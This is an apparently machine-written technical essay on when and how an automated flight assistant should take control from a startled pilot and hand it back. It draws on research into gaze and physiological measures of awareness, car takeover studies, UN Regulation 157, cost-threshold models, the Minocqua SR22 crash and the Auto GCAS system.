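The researchers tested the system with ten licensed pilots, half of them professionals, in a fast-jet simulator. Without alerts, the pilots' average awareness deviation was strongly correlated with their errors in holding altitude (0.88) and speed (0.75). The researchers compared the measure with flying accuracy and did not ask the pilots what they knew, so these correlations don't show that it captures awareness. Part of the correlation also comes from how the measure works, because a pilot who lets the altitude wander will have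 both larger errors and larger changes between glances, even if the glances are frequent.

With the alerts on, speed errors fell significantly, and the pilots noticed warnings in 1.2 seconds on average, compared with 4.0 seconds without alerts. But the session with alerts always came second, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The pilots also lost trust in the system when it gave false alarms.

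A real cockpit would make the measurement harder because the instruments are closer together. The eye tracker's average error was about 1 degree, or 1.3 centimetres on a screen 70 centimetres away. That could be enough to confuse two neighbouring readings.

Even a perfect eye tracker could not show what the pilot had understood. In *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, Mumaw and Billman point out that pilots may look at a reading without taking it in, and may know things they have not looked at directly. They suggest combining eye tracking with other evidence, such as control inputs or pilots' self-reports.

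De Winter and colleagues are more optimistic about using gaze to measure awareness. In their experiment, 86 people watched six dials for about ten minutes and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. Every 90 seconds, the screen went blank and they wrote down the state of the dials. People who more often looked at a dial as its pointer crossed the limit also detected more crossings, with a correlation of 0.78. The accuracy of their written answers was only weakly related to how well they detected crossings.

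The result is less useful for a handback because the task mostly required looking at the right dial in time, with little comprehension. The 0.78 is also a correlation between people's averages over the whole session. An assistant would have to judge one pilot at one moment, and the correlation for individual crossings was 0.31.

Looking at something for longer can even be a bad sign. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) tested 25 military students as they protected a simulated convoy, using a display that highlighted important changes they had not looked at within 3 seconds. The students performed better with the highlighting, but those who looked longer and more often at critical areas tended to perform worse. A long look may mean that someone is struggling to understand what they see.

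The pattern of glances is also hard to interpret. Gaze entropy measures how spread out or unpredictable a person's glances are. *Investigating the Feasibility of Using Eye-Tracking Metrics as Indicators of Situation Awareness* (2025) reports that higher entropy went with greater awareness in flight training. But *From Gaze Allocation to Scan Sequences*, a study of simulated instrument approaches, notes that earlier research found experienced pilots' glances to be more focused than those of novices. High entropy could therefore mean that a pilot is scanning well or searching in confusion.

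### Combining gaze with signals from the body

Other researchers have trained software to predict awareness from several signals at once. *Situation Awareness Discrimination Based on Physiological Features for High-Stress Flight Tasks* describes software that used eye movements, heart rhythm and the brain's electrical activity to sort 30-second recordings from a flying task into low, moderate and high awareness. It was right 83.4 percent of the time, while always choosing the most common category would have been right 40 percent of the time.

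The 12 participants were graduate students trained on a fighter simulator, and each flew six combat missions. The category treated as true was based 43 percent on SART ratings, which are the participants' own opinions of their awareness, and the rest on SAGAT answers.

More importantly for a handback, the researchers cut 72 missions, each up to ten minutes long, into 592 recordings and gave every recording from a mission the same label. The software therefore had no examples of awareness returning partway through a flight. It may also have learned to recognise the missions themselves, since some took place by day and others at night.

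Smith and colleagues tried to predict scores for each level separately. They measured eye movements, electrical activity and blood oxygen in the brain, heart activity, skin conductance and breathing. They report their results as Q², which compares the software's errors on data it has not seen with the errors from predicting the average score every time:

Q² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors ÷ sum of squared errors from predicting the average).

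A perfect prediction has a Q² of 1, and one no better than the average has a Q² of 0.

| Level | Eyes alone | Eyes and electrical brain activity | All six kinds of signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Comprehension | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Projection | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| All levels together | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

These predictions are better than chance but still poor. For comprehension, a Q² of 0.29 means the typical error was only about 16 percent smaller than if the average had been predicted every time. Another way of combining the same six signals gave a Q² of 0.00 for comprehension. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their predictions may not yet be useful in real operations.

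The predictions would probably be worse for a new pilot, because the software had already trained on other data from every participant. Each score was also an average over three neighbouring pauses, covering about six minutes of the exercise, and the pilot on final approach would have landed or crashed within that time.

The heart, skin and breathing signals each predicted awareness significantly less well than the eyes or the brain's electrical activity, which is a good reason not to treat a calmer body as proof that awareness has returned. When a startle classifier stops detecting startle, the bodily reaction may be over, but the pilot could still wrongly believe that the autopilot is working. Correctly understanding a dangerous failure may also make a pilot's heart race.

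### How drivers resume control

Car researchers have studied the return of control much more than aviation researchers have. When an automated car can't handle a situation, it signals the driver to take over, often while the driver is reading or watching a video. *When Context Dominates* (2026) describes such drivers as "out of the loop", meaning they are less aware of the situation and slower to respond. It also cites evidence that alerts adapted to the driver's mental state can improve the takeover.

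Researchers time the driver's return in different ways. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and distinguished physical readiness, such as having hands on the wheel, from the first conscious input. Researchers usually count an input as conscious when the driver turns the wheel more than 2 degrees or presses the brake more than 10 percent of the way. The time to physical readiness changes little between traffic situations, perhaps because reaching for the wheel is close to a reflex, so having hands on the controls is poor evidence that a person understands the situation.

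Drivers take longer to steer well than to start steering. Lv, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface*, timed how long drivers took to steer steadily in a real car. The last column of the table converts each time into height lost while descending at 700 feet a minute.

| What the driver has done | Average time after the request | Equivalent descent |
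|---|---|---|
| First conscious input, reports from four car manufacturers | 1.1 seconds | 13 feet |
| First conscious input, 520 cases from the research literature | 2.7 seconds | 32 feet |
| Steady steering, with forces on the wheel to guide the driver | 4.4 seconds | 51 feet |
| Steady steering, as the automation's steering force faded out | 8.0 seconds | 93 feet |

The averages of individual studies varied widely, from 0.7 to 19.8 seconds in the 520 cases. Liang and colleagues also note that a minority of drivers take much longer than average. In one study, older drivers who had been reading took 4.3 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8, so someone two standard deviations slower than that average would need about 8 seconds.

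These figures measure when drivers acted, which can be before they understood the situation. A fast response may even be worse, because drivers with little time tend to respond sooner but control the car less well. Saito, Wada and Sonoda (2018) note in *Control Authority Transfer Method for Automated-to-Manual Driving Via a Shared Authority Mode* that steering can be unstable after a transfer even when drivers have been watching the road.

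The driving times are probably closer to a minimum than to a realistic estimate for a startled pilot. The drivers were usually distracted rather than startled, and they were not recovering from an event such as a lightning strike. A driver can also learn a lot from one look at the road, while a pilot in cloud has to combine several instrument readings. Pilots have more training, though, which may partly offset these differences.

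### Comparing the pilot's inputs with the assistant's

The assistant could also let the pilot start steering and compare the pilot's inputs with its own before giving them full weight. Lv and colleagues tested this with 26 drivers on a closed track. The car drove itself at 36 kilometres an hour while the driver read the news on a phone, then prompted the driver to take over on a bend or during a lane change.

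The system worked in three steps.

1. It set a limit on the driver's share of control, starting at 30 percent and rising to 60 and then 90 or 100 percent. The limit depended on whether the driver was paying attention and how stiff the driver's arms were.
2. It compared the driver's turning force on the wheel with the force that the automation had calculated was necessary. The driver's score was the smaller of the limit and

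   driver's force ÷ necessary force.

If the bend required 1 newton-metre and the driver applied 0.6, the score was 60 percent, if the limit allowed it. The automation supplied the rest, and forces on the wheel guided the driver towards the right input. The driver got full control once the score had stayed between 90 and 100 percent for 1.5 seconds.

Drivers reached this standard in 4.4 seconds on average, but the guidance pushed them towards the input that the test required. A driver could therefore pass by following the wheel without knowing why it was turning.

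The test would need several changes before it could work for a startled pilot. As printed, the formula caps the score at 100 percent, so a driver who applied twice the necessary force could still get a perfect score, and a startled pilot may overreact in this way. The system also treats stiff arms as a sign of readiness, although startle tenses the muscles.

The ratio is also unusable when the necessary force is close to zero, as Lv and colleagues acknowledge. This happens on a straight road, and also on a steady approach in smooth air. An assistant could instead use the difference between the pilot's command and its own, for example by requiring the pilot to stay within 2° of its pitch command for 10 seconds. But an unconscious pilot would also pass if the assistant barely needed to move the controls. The test should therefore count only periods in which the aircraft needed a clear correction,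 such as a change of at least 3° after a gust (all these figures are illustrative). In calm air, the assistant might have to wait a long time for such a period.

If the pilot's inputs have no effect during the test, the aircraft responds only to the assistant, so the pilot gets no feedback and can't learn from a mistake. A pilot who pulled too hard would see the aircraft fly perfectly and might conclude that the pull was right. Giving the pilot a small share of the authority would provide some feedback, but the assistant would still correct most of the error.

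Lv and colleagues tested only normal driving, and nobody appears to have tested this kind of comparison on pilots recovering from startle.

### When a different input is better

A mismatch can also mean that the pilot has seen something the assistant has not detected. Suppose the pilot sees a vehicle on the runway and pulls up to 10° nose-up, while the assistant continues the approach at 3° nose-down. The commands are 13° apart, so the pilot would fail the comparison despite making the right decision, and a pilot who also missed the vehicle and continued the approach would pass.

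*Indirect Shared Control of Highly Automated Vehicles for Cooperative Driving* (2017) uses a mathematical model of a driver to show the effects of this problem. Giving the automation more authority made a path easier to follow when the driver and the automation agreed on it, but made the driver steer harder when only the driver was trying to avoid an obstacle. The paper proposes monitoring the driver's intention and shifting authority when the driver and the automation disagree, but the driver's input dropped suddenly after each shift.

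The automation can also be at fault. *Who's the Boss* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020) compared several ways of dividing control between a driver and an automated system. When faults occurred, sharing control led to fewer collisions with obstacles than giving either one sole control. This is a reason not to treat the assistant's command as the only correct answer.

Alternatively, the assistant could judge whether the pilot's manoeuvre is safe, even if the assistant would have done something else. *Validation of critical maneuvers based on shared control* (2024) describes a car that does this when the driver tries to overtake. The car reduces its steering force to let the driver proceed if overtaking is safe, and resists more strongly if it isn't. *Autonomous steering system keeps human drivers engaged* describes a system that recalculates its own path whenever the driver steers, instead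 of treating the input as a command to switch off. Its developers tested it in a modified vehicle with five drivers.

A safe manoeuvre is weak evidence of awareness. Pulling up from 1,150 feet may be safe for several seconds whether the pilot has decided to abandon the landing or is pulling back in fright. The assistant could look for the rest of the procedure. A pilot who is deliberately climbing away would normally add power, raise the nose to a suitable angle and then begin to retract the flaps, while a startled pilot might only pull back. If the pilot's intention was unclear, the assistant could ask, "Are you going around?" ("going around" is the usual term for abandoning a landing). A clear "yes" followed by the right power setting would be better evidence than either the pull or the answer alone.

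## When and how to return control

The pilot's awareness is only one part of the decision to hand back control. A pilot who fully understands an emergency may still be unable to take over safely at that moment, because the aircraft is too low or halfway through a turn, or because the pilot is busy with a checklist.

### Four conditions for a handback

A safe handback needs a fit pilot, a stable aircraft, enough time margin and the pilot's explicit acceptance. None of these is enough alone.

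| Condition met | Why it may not be enough |
|---|---|
| Fit pilot | The pilot answers every question correctly, but the assistant is in a steep turn to avoid another aircraft |
| Stable aircraft | The descent is steady, but the pilot is still dazed |
| Enough time margin | The aircraft is at 3,000 feet, but the pilot is unconscious |
| Explicit acceptance | The pilot says "I have the controls" out of habit, two seconds after the lightning strike |

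Returning control can be unsafe even when the pilot is fit and accepts control and the aircraft is steady. At 350 feet, for example, the pilot would have only about 4 seconds of margin if stopping the descent still requires the last 300 feet.

A stable aircraft should stay on its path for several seconds with nobody touching the controls. Steady instruments don't prove that it would, because the assistant may be holding a constant force against a damaged control surface or badly adjusted trim. The pilot would feel that force suddenly on taking over. Before returning control, the assistant should trim away as much of the force as it can and warn the pilot about any that remains.

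The assistant should calculate the time margin on the assumption that the pilot will fly badly. In the earlier example, the spoken check ended at 870 feet with 49 seconds left. If the pilot took 3 seconds to accept and the transfer took another 4, the aircraft would be at 788 feet with 42 seconds left. If the pilot then doubled the descent rate, the margin would drop to 21 seconds, and the assistant would have to notice the mistake and take control again within that time.

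A pilot should have to do more than say a familiar phrase to accept control from the AI assistant. The pilot flying Air France 447 said "I have the controls" as a learned reaction, before he understood what had happened. Requiring a spoken reply, a hand on the stick and a button press together would make it harder to accept control by reflex.

### The accident at Minocqua

On 11 September 2008, a Cirrus SR22 crashed on approach to Lakeland Airport, near Minocqua, Wisconsin, about two minutes after the pilot switched off the autopilot. The pilot and both passengers died. It was dusk, the aircraft was in cloud, and the weather was below the minimum for the approach. *Aviation Accident Summary CHI08FA282* reproduces the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, including times from the aircraft's data recorder.

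| Seconds after autopilot off | What the recorder shows |
|---|---|
| 0 | The pilot switches the autopilot off, and the final descent begins just afterwards |
| 18 | The flaps move to 50 percent |
| 103 | The descent starts to change into a climb |
| 108 | Engine speed reaches 2,590 rpm, up from 1,670 six seconds earlier |
| 110 | The nose is 45.5° up and the speed is 73 knots |
| 112 | The stall warning starts at 60 knots, with the aircraft banked 32° to the left |
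| 120 | The recording ends |

The pilot hand-flew the descent for more than a minute and a half, and the stall warning came 9 seconds after the aircraft began to climb. These recorded times suggest that the accident was more complicated than Flying magazine's account, in which the pilot lost control on switching from autopilot to hand-flying. The NTSB gave the probable cause as a failure to maintain airspeed during the missed approach, the climb that follows when a pilot abandons a landing. It also blamed the pilot's lack of experience in this type of operation, the charter company's loss of control over its flights, and poor oversight by the FAA.

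The return to hand-flying was still badly timed because it left the pilot to fly the hardest part of the approach, in cloud and close to the ground. The NTSB interpreted the pilot's use of the autopilot as a sign of poor proficiency, either in flying this model in cloud or in operating its autopilot. According to RecallCheck's *Cirrus Design Corporation SR22*, which carries a longer version of the NTSB's account, the pilot had 2,212 flight hours but had never flown an SR22 before training that began in June 2008.

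As far as anyone knows, the pilot was not startled when he switched off the autopilot. Another pilot who heard him on the radio shortly before the crash thought he sounded "fine, alert, calm". He had also chosen to fly by hand, so a handback rule that required only that he be calm and accept control would have let him proceed. A test of whether he could hold a steady descent might have let him proceed too. A pilot is fit for a handback only if he can fly whatever comes next, which on an approach in bad weather includes a missed approach.

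### Why the two thresholds should differ

The Minocqua pilot had switched the autopilot off, on and off again within five minutes. Each change of control has some harm, c, which includes any jolt, the time the new controller needs to settle, and the risk that the pilot is unsure who is flying. The basic takeover rule left out c and gave a single threshold of F ÷ (F + M), where F is the harm from a needless takeover and M is the harm from a missed one.

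With c included, the expected costs depend on who is already flying.

| Flying now | Cost of no change | Cost of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | pM | (1 − p)F + c |
| Assistant | (1 − p)F | pM + c |

Here F also stands for the harm from keeping control away from a pilot who could fly. The assistant should take over when pM > (1 − p)F + c, which rearranges to

p > (F + c) ÷ (F + M).

It should return control when (1 − p)F > pM + c, which rearranges to

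p < (F − c) ÷ (F + M).

With illustrative values of F = 1, M = 20 and c = 0.5, the takeover threshold is 1.5 ÷ 21 ≈ 0.071 and the handback threshold is 0.5 ÷ 21 ≈ 0.024. Between the two thresholds, whoever is flying keeps flying. Garmin's ESP has the same kind of gap between its thresholds for engaging and disengaging.

The next table shows the effect on an invented series of estimates. The pilot is flying at the start, and the assistant updates p every three seconds.

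| Time | p | Flying with one threshold (0.048) | Flying with two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0.100 | Assistant | Assistant |
| 3 seconds | 0.060 | Assistant | Assistant |
| 6 seconds | 0.045 | Pilot | Assistant |
| 9 seconds | 0.052 | Assistant | Assistant |
| 12 seconds | 0.044 | Pilot | Assistant |
| 15 seconds | 0.050 | Assistant | Assistant |
| 18 seconds | 0.035 | Pilot | Assistant |
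| 21 seconds | 0.022 | Pilot | Pilot |

With one threshold, control changes hands six times in 18 seconds, for a total switching penalty of 3, while using two thresholds reduces this to two changes and a penalty of 1.

The gap prevents control from bouncing back and forth only if it is wider than the noise in p. Under the detector accuracy assumed earlier, lightning alone puts p at 0.10, a calm reading lowers it to 0.022, and a startle reading then raises it back to 0.10. Alternating readings would cross both thresholds each time, and control could change hands every three seconds. If c were 0.6, the thresholds would be 0.076 and 0.019, and a single calm reading would no longer be enough for a handback. Two more calm readings than startle readings would lower the probability that the pilot is startled from 50 percent to about 1.6 percent. In this example, one startled pilot in five cannot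 fly safely, so p would be about 0.003, which is low enough.

A small change in a guessed value should not have such a large effect. A more robust design would set a minimum time between switches and require all four handback conditions to be met, so that a single wrist-sensor reading could not trigger a handback.

The handback threshold also depends on the time margin. The thresholds below assume that M is inversely proportional to the margin, as in the earlier model, and that the aircraft descends at 700 feet a minute.

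| Height | Time margin | Takeover threshold | Handback threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 feet | 13 seconds | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| 1,150 feet | 73 seconds | 0.051 | 0.017 |
| 1,500 feet | 103 seconds | 0.071 | 0.024 |
| 3,000 feet | 231 seconds | 0.152 | 0.051 |

At 3,000 feet, the assistant can accept about three times as much doubt about the pilot as at 1,150 feet, because there is more time to correct a mistake. Near the ground, c would also rise. If c exceeded F, the handback threshold would be negative, and the assistant would never return control on its own initiative. Keeping control is sensible just before touchdown if the assistant can land the aircraft.

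### A staged return after the lightning strike

Climbing away before handing back control would give the pilot in the running example more time. The European project Man4Gen, which studied how airline crews deal with unexpected events, developed a guide that supports this order. As Flying summarises it, pilots should first stabilise the flight path, then deal with immediate threats and make a short-term plan that gives them more time, and only then try to identify the problem. The guide also suggests that a pilot flying alone consider using the autopilot.

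The rest of the sequence is an illustration, not a tested procedure. Suppose the assistant takes control ten seconds after the strike, at 1,383 feet, and climbs at 700 feet a minute to 3,000 feet.

| Stage | Seconds after the strike | What the assistant does | What the pilot must do to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 10–149 | Flies the aircraft and prompts slow breathing | Nothing yet |
| Briefing | 149–164 | Reports what failed and what is still working | Acknowledge |
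| Check | 164–188 | Asks three questions about the situation | Answer correctly |
| Radio | 188–218 | Returns the radio and the choice of where to land | Make a sensible plan with air traffic control |
| Bank | 218–248 | Returns left and right control | Hold a heading and make one gentle turn |
| Pitch and power | 248–278 | Returns control of height and speed | Hold both steady |
| Watch | 278 onwards | Monitors the flight, ready to take over | Fly the aircraft |

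The whole return takes a little over four and a half minutes. On the original descent, the aircraft would have reached the ground after 129 seconds.

The assistant returns the radio first because a mistake there does not immediately disturb the flight path. The pilot's radio calls can also show whether they understand the situation. A pilot who asks for a long, straight approach because the autopilot has failed has probably understood what the failure means.

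To return control one axis at a time, the assistant needs a separate share of authority for each axis. Its share for bank falls from 1 to 0 while its share for pitch stays at 1. Before each shift, the assistant should wait until the pilot's command is close to its own, say within 2°, to avoid a jolt.

The axes interact, though. In a level turn at 30° of bank, the wings must produce about 1.15 times as much lift as in straight and level flight (1 ÷ cos 30°). If the assistant still controls pitch, it supplies the extra 15 percent, and the pilot may not notice that it was needed. The assistant should therefore return pitch control with the wings level, then have the pilot make another gentle turn.

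The assistant should return pitch and power together because both affect speed. At Minocqua, the speed was 73 knots and falling, with the engine at high power and the nose 45° up. An assistant that had returned pitch but kept control of power could have done little to prevent the stall.

The assistant should keep watching until the pilot has handled the next demanding change, such as the start of the descent or a missed approach. A fixed 60-second watch would have ended too early at Minocqua, where the trouble began 103 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. While the aircraft was at 3,000 feet, the assistant would take over again if p rose above 0.15, or sooner if the flight path became dangerous.

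When control returns in stages, a pilot who controls the bank while the assistant controls the height has more to keep track of than a pilot who controls everything or nothing. In the US Army experiment, forced transfers of separate tasks were associated with poorer comprehension. The display would have to show clearly who controls what, for example "You: bank. Assistant: height and speed." Researchers would need to compare a staged return with a single handover before recommending either.

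Climbing is also not always the best choice, because it requires working engines and controls and could take the aircraft back into the storm. With a fire on board or very little fuel, landing soon matters more than a careful handback.

### The timed return in automated cars

Automated cars already have an international rule for returning control. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that steer, accelerate and brake within a lane at up to 130 kilometres an hour, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The regulation first came into force in January 2021, according to United Nations treaty records.

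When the car needs the driver back, it issues a "transition demand".

| Time after the demand starts | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Gives a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and stops any entertainment on its screens |
| By 4 seconds | Escalates the warning, which must now include vibration or another signal the driver can feel |
| 10 seconds or later | Starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre" if the driver has not responded |
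| After that | Brakes to a stop with its hazard lights on, unless the driver takes control |

The car keeps driving while it prompts the driver to take over. For events that are known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the prompt has to come early enough that the car can still stop before the event if the driver never responds.

At 130 kilometres an hour, a car covers 361 metres in the 10 seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the normal upper limit for the manoeuvre, would take another 9 seconds and 163 metres. If the driver did not respond, the car could therefore be stationary after 19 seconds. The pilot's aircraft would descend 222 feet in the same time. It cannot stop as a car can in its lane, so an assistant that gets no answer must be able to keep flying, and eventually to land.

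Ten seconds is also short for a startled person, whose thinking may be impaired for up to a minute. Researchers have no firm formula for how much time to allow even ordinary drivers. Liang and colleagues describe only in qualitative terms how the time available affects the takeover, and call this a preliminary basis for setting such time limits. However, the 10 seconds is a minimum, and the driver can still take control while the car is slowing down.

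The regulation contains versions of most of the handback conditions. In response to a demand, the driver can take control by holding the wheel while attentive, or by deliberately overriding the system. The driver counts as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road or mirrors, or if their head movements show attention to driving. A separate check requires at least two signs in the past 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as blinking or a conscious body movement.

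These tests suit a driver who has been watching a film, but they would be too easy for a startled pilot. None of them tests comprehension, so a pilot might pass by gripping the stick and staring straight ahead without understanding what is happening.

The regulation also allows the car to reduce its steering support gradually after a handback, to help the driver get used to steering again. But the car may not automatically switch to another function that continuously controls steering or speed. This ban presumably keeps drivers from overestimating what the car is still doing. An aviation rule with the same wording could rule out a staged return in which the pilot takes back bank while the assistant keeps control of height and speed, unless the assistant counted as active until the last stage.

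A broader regulation may soon apply to automated cars. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to *The UN GTR for ADS* by AUTOCRYPT, a vehicle cybersecurity company, a system that relies on a person as backup must verify that the person is ready before transferring control. If nobody responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe state.

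A United Nations notice (2026) gives member countries six months from 30 July to object to the version that would become Regulation 185. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a related proposal under which Regulation 157 would no longer apply to lane-keeping systems approved under the new rules.

### When the assistant fails

A staged return is possible only if the assistant can keep flying the aircraft. If it can't, it may have to give control to a pilot who meets none of the conditions, as the autopilot on Air France 447 did.

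The threshold model can include this case. Let d be the probability that the assistant will lose control of the aircraft before the next chance to switch, and suppose that this would be as harmful as a missed takeover. Keeping control then costs dM + (1 − p)F, and the assistant should return control when

p < (F + dM − c) ÷ (F + M).

| Probability that the assistant loses control | Handback threshold |
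|---|---|
| 0 | 0.024 |
| 0.1 | 0.119 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.976 |

If the assistant is certain to lose control, it should hand over even to a pilot who is 97 percent likely to be unfit, because a small chance of a good recovery is better than none. The threshold for taking control should also be higher when the assistant is likely to fail.

The assistant may still be able to make the handback less abrupt. Regulation 157 requires a car to issue a transition demand as soon as it detects a failure that stops it from meeting the regulation's requirements. After a severe failure, the car can start the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately. Even if it can no longer meet every requirement, it must still aim to give the driver a safe transition.

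An aircraft assistant could have a simple backup mode that holds the current pitch and power for ten seconds without using the failed sensors. On the normal approach, the aircraft would descend 117 feet in that time. The mode would be useless if the current pitch was the problem, or if the failure had disabled the motors that move the controls.

The warning should tell the pilot what to do before explaining the failure, for instance, "Take control. Hold this pitch and power. Speed readings unreliable." The risk of sudden failure is another reason to climb early, because a pilot who unexpectedly gets control at 3,000 feet has more time than one at 1,000 feet.

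### When the pilot demands control too early

A startled pilot may grab the stick, and the assistant has to distinguish this from a deliberate attempt to take control. Regulation 157 addresses a similar problem in cars by requiring a threshold for steering overrides that specifies both a force and a duration and varies with how attentive the driver is. It also requires the off switch to have protection against accidental use, such as needing a double press.

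After a startle, how long a pilot presses is probably a better sign that they mean to take control than how hard they press, because the reflex tenses the muscles but lasts at most about 1.5 seconds. An assistant could require 2 seconds of steady pressure or a double press. An aircraft descending at 1,400 feet a minute would lose about 47 feet during the 2-second wait. Some mistaken demands would still pass the test, because a frightened pilot might hold on for longer.

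If the demand is deliberate but p is still 0.10, the assistant would take control back at once under the takeover rule. The pilot might then press the button again, and the two could struggle for control, as the copilots of Air France 447 did. To prevent this, a deliberate demand could temporarily switch off takeovers based on the pilot's condition, leaving only those based on a dangerous flight path.

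The regulation also allows a narrow exception to the driver's override. The car may reduce or suppress a driver's input if it detects that the input would create an imminent risk of collision. It may also delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre until that risk has passed. Similarly, an assistant pulling out of a dive could finish levelling off before it returned control, provided it told the pilot what it was doing. The case for delay would be much weaker on a normal approach.

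### When the pilot does not take control back

If the pilot doesn't respond to an offer of control, the assistant should keep flying. The assistant can repeat the offer, but should not treat a long wait as evidence that the pilot has recovered. A pilot who wakes after fainting should start again with the briefing, even if the return of control had already reached a later stage.

How long the assistant can keep control depends on whether it can land. If it can, it should choose an airport and alert air traffic control while there is plenty of fuel. If it can't, d rises towards 1 as the fuel runs out, and returning control to almost any conscious pilot eventually becomes the better choice under the model.

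A fit pilot may also prefer to leave the assistant in control. The crew of a King Air did this in 2025, when they let an emergency system land the aircraft. When the pilot agrees to this, the harm from the assistant keeping control, F, is small. If F fell to 0.2 while c stayed at 0.5, the handback threshold would be negative, and the assistant would keep flying until the pilot asked for control or the assistant could no longer fly safely.

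That preference can be a mistake if the automation needs help that the pilot cannot give. Kenny, writing for AOPA, describes another fatal accident, in which a pilot fairly new to the Cirrus lost control while trying to reset the autopilot's altitude and heading. Kenny thinks the most obvious way out was to disconnect the autopilot and fly the climb by hand. If a pilot declines the controls, the assistant should therefore immediately show what it can do without help, with a message such as "Assistant can hold height for 40 minutes. Assistant cannot land."

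## Emergency takeover systems already in service

Some fighters and small civil aircraft have systems that can take control in an emergency without the pilot's approval. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulls US fighters away from the ground and then gives control back. Garmin's Emergency Autoland flies the aircraft to an airport and lands it. Both follow fixed rules, and neither measures the pilot's awareness before returning control.

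| Step | Auto GCAS | Emergency Autoland |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A predicted collision with the ground | A button, an unresponsive pilot or a loss of cabin pressure |
| Takeover | Rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up | Chooses an airport, flies there and lands |
| Pilot override | An override function and an off switch | The autopilot disconnect button |
| Handback | Automatic, once the aircraft is clear of the ground | Only if someone cancels the system |

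### Predicting a collision with the ground

Auto GCAS is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, cites Air Force statistics on its *Auto GCAS* page that attribute 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents. The pilot may have passed out in a hard turn, become disoriented, or concentrated on a target for too long. Older systems only sounded a warning, which an unconscious pilot cannot respond to. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) points out that a disoriented pilot may also respond to a warning with the wrong manoeuvre.

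The version on the F-16 works in four steps. Niedober (2014) describes the first three, and Air Force Reserve Command the last.

1. The navigation system places the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain.
2. Software projects the aircraft's path across the map.
3. It extracts a profile of the terrain around that path.
4. When the predicted path touches the profile, the system's autopilot starts the recovery.

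The recovery is an abrupt roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at 5 g, in which the wings produce five times as much lift as in level flight. The pull-up itself uses height, so the software also needs to know how the aircraft performs. If the speed stays constant, the height lost in the pull-up is roughly

v²(1 − cos γ) ÷ ((n − 1)g),

where v is the speed, γ is the angle of the dive, n is the strength of the pull (here 5) and g is the acceleration due to gravity. In a 30° dive at 600 miles an hour, an aircraft pulling 5 g loses about 800 feet. An aircraft that could safely pull only 2.5 g would lose about 2,150 feet, so a system for airliners would have to act much earlier.

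The F-22 has a simpler version. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* explains that the pilot sets a minimum altitude, which the software uses as a floor regardless of the terrain below.

### A deliberately late trigger

The designers of Auto GCAS followed three principles, in order of importance: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, and if the system kept interrupting them, they might switch it off and lose its protection.

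The designers therefore had to find out how late the system had to act for pilots not to object. In flight tests, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they reached their comfort limit. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. Lyons and colleagues call the result a nuisance budget, which is the time between when an automatic recovery stops being a nuisance and when the aircraft's best possible recovery would only just clear the ground.

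Auto GCAS acts when the time margin has shrunk to 1.5 seconds, according to Koltai, Ho and colleagues in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*.

Earlier designs had used height above the ground instead of time, which works badly because the height an aircraft needs depends heavily on its path. In the 30° dive above, the fighter descends 660 feet in 1.5 seconds and then needs 800 feet to pull out, so the recovery must start at about 1,460 feet. In a 5° dive at the same speed, it could start at about 140 feet. These figures leave out the time the aircraft needs to roll upright. A fixed trigger height that was safe for the steep dive would constantly interrupt low-level flying.

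The late trigger also makes it less important to monitor the pilot's condition. Pilots told Koltai and colleagues that Auto GCAS does not act sooner than they would. By the time it acts, a pilot who was following the situation would normally have pulled up, so the impairment probability, p, is high even without heart-monitor or eye-tracker readings. A startle detector that acts in the first few seconds cannot use the pilot's inaction as evidence in this way.

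Before the system takes over, two arrowheads called chevrons appear at the left and right of the head-up display, which projects flight information into the pilot's forward view. They move towards each other and meet when the recovery begins. Some test pilots liked the chevrons because they gave a pilot the chance to pull up before the system did. Others worried that pilots would use them to judge how close to the ground they could fly. Pilots who tested the system during development tended to want the chevrons off by default, while those who tested it for operational use tended to want them on.

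On the F-35, the system first prompts the pilot to act and takes control only if the pilot does not respond, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics. This resembles the design in which an assistant acts unless the pilot vetoes it, except that the pilot must correct the flight path, not just press a button to object.

### How fighter pilots get control back

Auto GCAS keeps pulling up until the aircraft is sure to clear the terrain, and then returns control to the pilot. It does not check whether the pilot is conscious, knows what happened or is ready to fly.

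In 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre with the Arizona Air National Guard, and the aircraft dived. Auto GCAS began the recovery at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, according to Fighter Sweep, a military aviation website. The student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder. The aircraft had fully recovered less than 30 seconds after the loss of control. The instructor told Air Combat Command that he could not tell whether the system or the student had saved the aircraft until he saw a recording of the head-up display after the flight.

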